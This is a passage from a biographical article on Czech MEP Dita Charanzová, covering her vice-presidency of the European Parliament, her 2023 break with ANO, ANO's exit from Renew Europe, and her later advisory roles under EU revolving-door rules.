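MEPs elect the Parliament's fourteen vice-presidents for two and a half years, half a parliamentary term. A political group, or one-twentieth of all MEPs, can nominate a candidate. MEPs vote in secret and can choose several names on a single ballot paper. Candidates chosen on more than half of the valid ballots are elected. If seats are left over, the remaining candidates go to a second round under the same rule. In a third round, if needed, those with the most votes win.

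| | 3 July 2019 | 18 January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates in the first round | 17 | 18 |
| Elected in the first round | 11 | 9 |
| Charanzová's votes | 395 | 406 |
| Her place among the fourteen | 8th | 9th |

The 2019 figures come from a Parliament announcement that the Lithuanian site L24 reprinted, and B2 Pro (2019) gives the same number of votes for Charanzová. Heidi Hautala, a Finnish Green, won in the first round with 336 votes, so Charanzová had at least 59 more than she needed. The European Parliament's *Parliament’s new Vice-Presidents and Quaestors* gives the 2022 results, including the exact threshold. With 680 valid ballots, the required majority was 341, and she received 65 votes more than that.

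The order of the vice-presidents depends first on the round in which they win and then on how many votes they receive. Marcel Kolaja, a member of the Czech Pirate Party who later opposed Charanzová on facial recognition, received 426 votes in 2019 but ranked twelfth because he did not win until the second round.

These results are an uncertain measure of popularity because the groups try to divide the posts roughly according to their size, and their members often vote for one another's candidates. Renew Europe had 108 MEPs in July 2019, so at least 287 of Charanzová's votes came from outside the group, but many of those voters may have been following an agreement between groups.

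A comparison with the other liberal candidates is more informative, since they presumably benefited from the same bargain. In 2019 she received 32 more votes than Nicola Beer of Germany. In the first round of 2022 she was 80 votes ahead of the Slovak Michal Šimečka and 91 ahead of Beer, neither of whom was elected until the second round. These margins are decent evidence that she had personal support in other groups, though the ballot was secret, so there is no record of who voted for her or why. In a statement published by the ALDE Party, she called her 2019 election "a tribute to the hard work of the last five years" on digital policy and consumer rights.

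### What the office involved

A vice-president can stand in for the President when necessary, most visibly by chairing a plenary sitting. The chair calls speakers, keeps order and puts texts to the vote, but has no more say over a law than any other MEP. Charanzová could therefore continue her legislative work and remain Renew's coordinator in IMCO.

The vice-presidents also sit in the Bureau with the President and five quaestors. The quaestors are MEPs who look after members' administrative affairs, and they have only an advisory role in the Bureau. The Bureau prepares the first draft of the Parliament's own budget and decides on staff and organisation. It has little to do with the content of EU laws. The President assigns each vice-president a portfolio after consulting them.

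The ALDE Party's list of Charanzová's duties after the 2022 election began with cybersecurity, including the integrity of European elections. The subject suited her work on digital law, but national authorities organise the voting and count the ballots, so a vice-president has no direct control over election security. Her responsibilities within the Bureau concerned the Parliament's own administration.

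She was also responsible for relations with national parliaments, which examine proposed EU laws and can object that a matter should be left to the member states. She dealt with the French, Belgian and Luxembourg authorities over the Parliament's places of work. MEPs travel between Brussels and Strasbourg, and part of the staff is in Luxembourg. Many members would like a single seat, but the EU treaties fix the three locations, and only the national governments together can change them.

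Charanzová's task as Vice-President was to stand in for the President in dealings with North and Latin America. The role was representative, but it suited her background as a former trade diplomat who had trained in Madrid and taken up the Venezuelan cause.

Her portfolio also included the European Citizen's Prize, although it is missing from the ALDE Party's list. The Parliament gives this honorary award to people and organisations whose projects bring Europeans together or promote the EU's values.

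Holding these assignments is not evidence that she made the Parliament harder to hack or improved its relations with Latin America. Her public engagements are a little easier to trace. For example, the Council of Europe listed her as a speaker at its 2023 World Forum for Democracy under her title of Vice-President. The listing confirms the representative side of the job but doesn't show what changed as a result. The laws she worked on are much better evidence of her influence in those years than her portfolio is.

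## The break with ANO and advisory work after Parliament

In June 2023, a year before the next European election, Charanzová announced that she would not stand for ANO again, citing the movement's conservative and nationalist direction. Her daily work changed little, although Politico had predicted "sweeping consequences" in its 21 June headline about the break. A national party cannot take back an MEP's seat, and she remained a vice-president of the Parliament until her term ended in July 2024.

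With this decision she probably gave up a third term. She had led ANO's list in 2019, and anyone near the top of it could expect to win a seat in 2024. ANO might not have offered her first place again, and politicians leave after ten years for many reasons, but giving up a likely seat makes her stated reason more believable. She did not return to the Parliament on another party's list.

### How the disagreement grew

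Charanzová had publicly expressed doubts about Babiš well before 2023. In November 2017, when he was about to become prime minister, the Czech daily Hospodářské noviny published an interview with her under a headline giving her view that he could be a leader for Central Europe, though she did not like everything about him. Pavel Telička left ANO that year, but Charanzová stayed and led its list in the 2019 European Parliament election.

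ANO went into opposition after the 2021 national election and increasingly campaigned against decisions made in Brussels. Pollak's bachelor's thesis at Palacký University in Olomouc, *„Voting behaviour" coby aspekt „legislative behaviour" hnutí ANO v Evropském parlamentu* (2024), describes ANO as having settled into a nationalist and conservative position, with talk of a "Brussels diktat" and the EU's "green madness". This is close to Charanzová's own description. Pollak adds that ANO still formally supported European integration and did not call itself Eurosceptic.

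That ambiguity helps explain how ANO could remain in a liberal group for so long. Pollak cites the political scientists Kopeček and Hloušek, who called the arrangement a "hyper-pragmatic alliance". It gave the liberals more seats and ANO a place in one of the Parliament's larger groups. It also let Charanzová work as a fairly conventional European liberal while her party at home moved away from liberalism.

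CNN Prima News' *Řekli ne ANO* listed Charanzová with Telička and Ivo Vondrák, the governor of the Moravian-Silesian Region, among well-known politicians who had fallen out with ANO. Petr Ježek had also left, so three of the four MEPs elected for ANO in 2014 had now broken with it.

Věra Jourová, the Czech member of the European Commission, was more cautious. In 2023 she said she would watch ANO's European campaign before deciding whether to remain a member, and might leave if it conflicted with her values, according to Radio Prague International's *Jourová to decide on ANO future depending on tone of Euro election*. She later left, but said she was doing so to pursue an academic career, and Babiš called the parting amicable, as Radio Prague International's *Outgoing Vice-President of the European Commission Věra Jourová leaving ANO* reports. Her departure is therefore weaker evidence than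 Charanzová's of a dispute over ANO's direction, although her earlier warning shows that Charanzová was not the only one worried about it.

Babiš proposed Klára Dostálová, a former minister for regional development, to lead the 2024 list. CNN Prima News reported that he called her the best expert on obtaining EU funds and the best person to fight for Czech citizens' interests in the Parliament. ANO hoped to keep the six seats it had won under Charanzová.

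### Her status in ANO and the ALDE Party

Charanzová was probably never a member of ANO, although some biographies list her as one from 2014 to 2023. She stood as a non-party candidate in both elections, and there is no known record of her joining the movement in between. Czech election lists show both the party that nominated each candidate and the party the candidate belongs to, and short biographies often merge the two. The Council of Europe's *World Forum for Democracy 2022* (2022), for example, describes her as an MEP "for the ANO 2011 party", which is true of the list on which she won her seat. Her political association with ANO ended in 2023.

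Charanzová was a vice-president of the ALDE Party, to which ANO belonged, from 2018 until May 2023. This post was separate from her vice-presidency of the Parliament. It ended about a month before she announced her break with ANO, but there is no evidence that either event caused the other.

Her place in the Renew Europe parliamentary group did not depend on ANO. In January 2024, seven months after the break, she was still working as a shadow rapporteur. A speaker's biography for a conference at Harvard in February 2024 also lists her in Renew. She appears to have stayed in the group until her mandate ended.

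### ANO leaves the liberals

ANO won seven seats in June 2024, one more than in 2019, so losing Charanzová did not visibly hurt the party with voters. On 21 June, less than two weeks after the election, Babiš announced that ANO was leaving both Renew Europe and the ALDE Party.

He presented the decision as keeping ANO's campaign promises. According to Agence Europe's *Seven members of Czech party ANO 2011 leave Renew Europe group* (2024), he said that the party had campaigned to fight illegal migration, fundamentally change the Green Deal (the EU's programme of climate laws) and repeal the ban on combustion engines, an EU rule that was due to end sales of new petrol and diesel cars from 2035. Above all, he wanted the Czech Republic to remain a sovereign country, and talks with Renew had convinced him that he could not pursue this programme within the group.

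Brussels Signal (2024) reports that Babiš also thought Renew wanted to turn the EU into a federation, at the expense of small and medium-sized countries. He objected to ending national vetoes and to transnational lists, on which candidates would compete for votes across the whole EU.

These complaints had already appeared in ANO's European election programme. In his foreword, Babiš attacked EU bureaucracy, limits on national sovereignty and "social engineering", and accused the EU of being obsessed with Ukraine and armaments. Viktor Daněk of the Prague think tank EUROPEUM was not surprised by the split. He said the programmes of ANO and Renew were completely opposed on every key issue, according to EUROPEUM's *Withdrawal of ANO from the Renew Europe party in the European Parliament* (2024).

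Charanzová and Babiš described much the same change in ANO, though she called it nationalism and he called it defending sovereignty and being faithful to voters. They disagreed mainly about whether the party's new direction was right. This disagreement mattered a good deal for the kind of work she did. A product safety law that binds every member state, or a common price cap on calls, requires governments to accept joint decisions, including some they would not have made alone. A politician can support such laws and still oppose the Green Deal or a federal Europe, but supporting them becomes harder in a party that campaigns against EU regulation in general.

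Valérie Hayer, who chaired Renew, called the separation a "divorce that was long overdue". She said that ANO had chosen a populist path and that the two had drifted apart "exponentially" over the previous month. Charanzová's announcement a year earlier suggests that the problem was visible long before that. Renew had good reason to tolerate it, since each member party added to its size. Agence Europe notes that Hayer had also raised the possibility of excluding the Dutch liberals of the VVD, who had formed a coalition with Geert Wilders's far-right party, but that the idea faded after the group's poor election results.

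ANO's departure cut Renew from 81 members to 74, leaving it nine behind the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) in the contest for third-largest group. Liboreiro (2024) wrote in *EU Liberals dealt a new blow after Czechia's Andrej Babiš pulls out* that the departure further weakened the liberals' traditional role as kingmaker between left and right.

Babiš ruled out joining the ECR, where other Czech parties were already influential. The Civic Democrats, who then led the Czech government, had helped to found it. Babiš instead joined Viktor Orbán of Hungary and Herbert Kickl of Austria in launching a new alliance, Patriots for Europe, at the end of June. ANO's political foundation left the European Liberal Forum, a network of liberal think tanks, on 10 July. In its announcement, the European Liberal Forum (2024) regretted ANO's decision to sit with Orbán's Fidesz and other far-right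 parties.

Martin Hlaváček and Ondřej Knotek, who had entered the Parliament with Charanzová on ANO's 2019 list, were re-elected and moved to the Patriots. Had she stood and won, she would have had to follow them or break with ANO just after its voters had elected her. She avoided that choice by leaving a year early, and voters knew before the election that ANO no longer had her support.

### Advisory work in Brussels

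Charanzová's first known post after Parliament was at DGA Group, an international advisory firm whose services include public affairs and government relations. DGA Group (2025) announced in late January 2025 that she had joined its Brussels office as a senior adviser. Kieran O'Keeffe, who co-heads the office, praised her ability to navigate the EU institutions and her knowledge of digital policy and trade. The firm says she advises clients on regulatory and geopolitical challenges, mainly in the fields she worked on as an MEP.

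In May 2026 she became a senior adviser in the Brussels public policy practice of Covington, an American law firm. Covington appointed her together with Zeger Vercouteren, a former head of government affairs for Europe, the Middle East and Africa at Johnson & Johnson. Its other senior advisers include the former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt and the former European Commissioner for Trade Cecilia Malmström. Charanzová said she hoped her understanding of trends in EU digital policy would help clients who wanted to invest and innovate in Europe.

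According to Covington's profile of her, she is not a lawyer. She helps organisations anticipate and respond to EU legislation, and explains how the institutions, especially the Parliament, set their priorities. Covington cites her relevant experience with laws including the Digital Services Act and the General Product Safety Regulation. Neither firm names her clients, so it is impossible to tell whether any of them has to comply with a law she negotiated.

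It is also unclear whether she still works for DGA Group. An undated profile on the firm's website describes her as a current senior adviser, but Covington's announcement omits the firm from its account of her career. Senior advisers often work part-time and for more than one organisation, so she could hold both posts, but the profile could equally be out of date.

### The rules for former MEPs

In April 2023 the Parliament's Bureau, to which Charanzová belonged as a vice-president, tightened the rules on former members in response to a corruption scandal unrelated to her. Former MEPs may not lobby the Parliament for six months after their mandate ends. Those who lobby it later must comply with the EU's Transparency Register, a public list of organisations that try to influence EU decisions, and they lose the easier access to the buildings that other former members have.

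This restriction covers only lobbying the Parliament. A former MEP may join an advisory firm immediately and explain to a client what a law requires or how a committee is likely to handle a proposal. Asking a former colleague to change an amendment on the client's behalf would be lobbying.

Charanzová's mandate ended in mid-July 2024, so the six-month ban on lobbying the Parliament ran until mid-January 2025. DGA announced her appointment about two weeks after that, and Covington announced hers about 22 months after she left the Parliament. She may have started work before these announcements, but the rules allowed an earlier start as long as she did not lobby the Parliament during the six months, and nothing suggests that she broke them.

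Six months is short compared with the two years during which former European Commissioners may not lobby the Commission on subjects from their old portfolio. One justification for the difference is that a Commissioner heads a policy field and can propose laws, whereas an MEP is one of about 700. This is less convincing for an MEP who, as rapporteur, led the negotiations on a law and may know its compromises better than almost anyone.

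### Should former legislators advise companies?

The main argument for allowing such work is that it spreads knowledge. EU laws are long and often ambiguous, and companies are more likely to comply if someone can explain what the legislators intended. For instance, an online marketplace preparing for the product safety rules has a legitimate interest in understanding why different kinds of notice have different deadlines. MEPs also need to earn a living after they leave, and very long restrictions would make politics less attractive to people without private wealth or a safe job to return to.

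Opponents worry that clients are buying access. A former MEP knows which colleagues might be persuaded and can often get a call returned, an advantage that large companies can afford more easily than consumer groups. There is some evidence that contacts are worth money. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that Washington lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator brought in about 24% less revenue when that senator left office. Their expertise had not changed, so clients had evidently been paying partly for the connection.

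The result concerns former staff in a different political system, and it cannot show what clients pay any particular adviser in Brussels for. Many of Charanzová's former colleagues also left the Parliament in 2024, which presumably reduced the value of her contacts there, though officials and re-elected members remained. Both firms emphasise her knowledge of policy and of the institutions, as one would expect them to do in public, so their statements are weak evidence of what her clients pay for.

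Another objection is that legislators who hope for a job in industry may go easier on future employers while still in office, and a ban on lobbying afterwards does nothing to prevent this. Such leniency is very hard to detect in one person's record. Charanzová favoured lighter rules for AI developers in 2022, but she had already warned against over-regulating robotics in 2016, and the product safety law she led placed new duties on online marketplaces. Her positions look fairly consistent over the decade, and they give no reason to think she shaped them to suit a later employer.

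A longer ban would reduce the value of a former MEP's contacts, but if it covered advice as well as lobbying, it would also limit access to useful knowledge. The case for disclosure is stronger. If advisory firms had to publish which clients a former MEP worked for, outsiders could compare the client list with the laws the MEP had negotiated, and former MEPs could still explain those laws to clients.

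### Board roles

Charanzová also holds positions at several policy organisations, most of which deal with European or international affairs. Such positions are usually unpaid.

| Organisation | Role | Known dates |
|---|---|---|
| Aspen Institute Central Europe | Vice-president | On the board since 2015; vice-president as of May 2026 |
| CEPS (Centre for European Policy Studies) | Board member | As of May 2026 |
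| European Council on Foreign Relations | Member | Not known |
| World Law Foundation | Trustee | Not known |

The Aspen Institute in Prague brings together people from politics, business and culture for discussions and leadership programmes. Charanzová's connection with it began early in her first term and continued through her break with ANO. Aspen Institute Central Europe lists her as its vice-president, but its biography of her still describes her as a sitting vice-president of the Parliament, so it doesn't show when she was appointed to the Aspen role.

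CEPS is a Brussels think tank that publishes research on EU policy, including digital regulation and trade. She sits on its board, which keeps her in touch with the debates she advises clients on.
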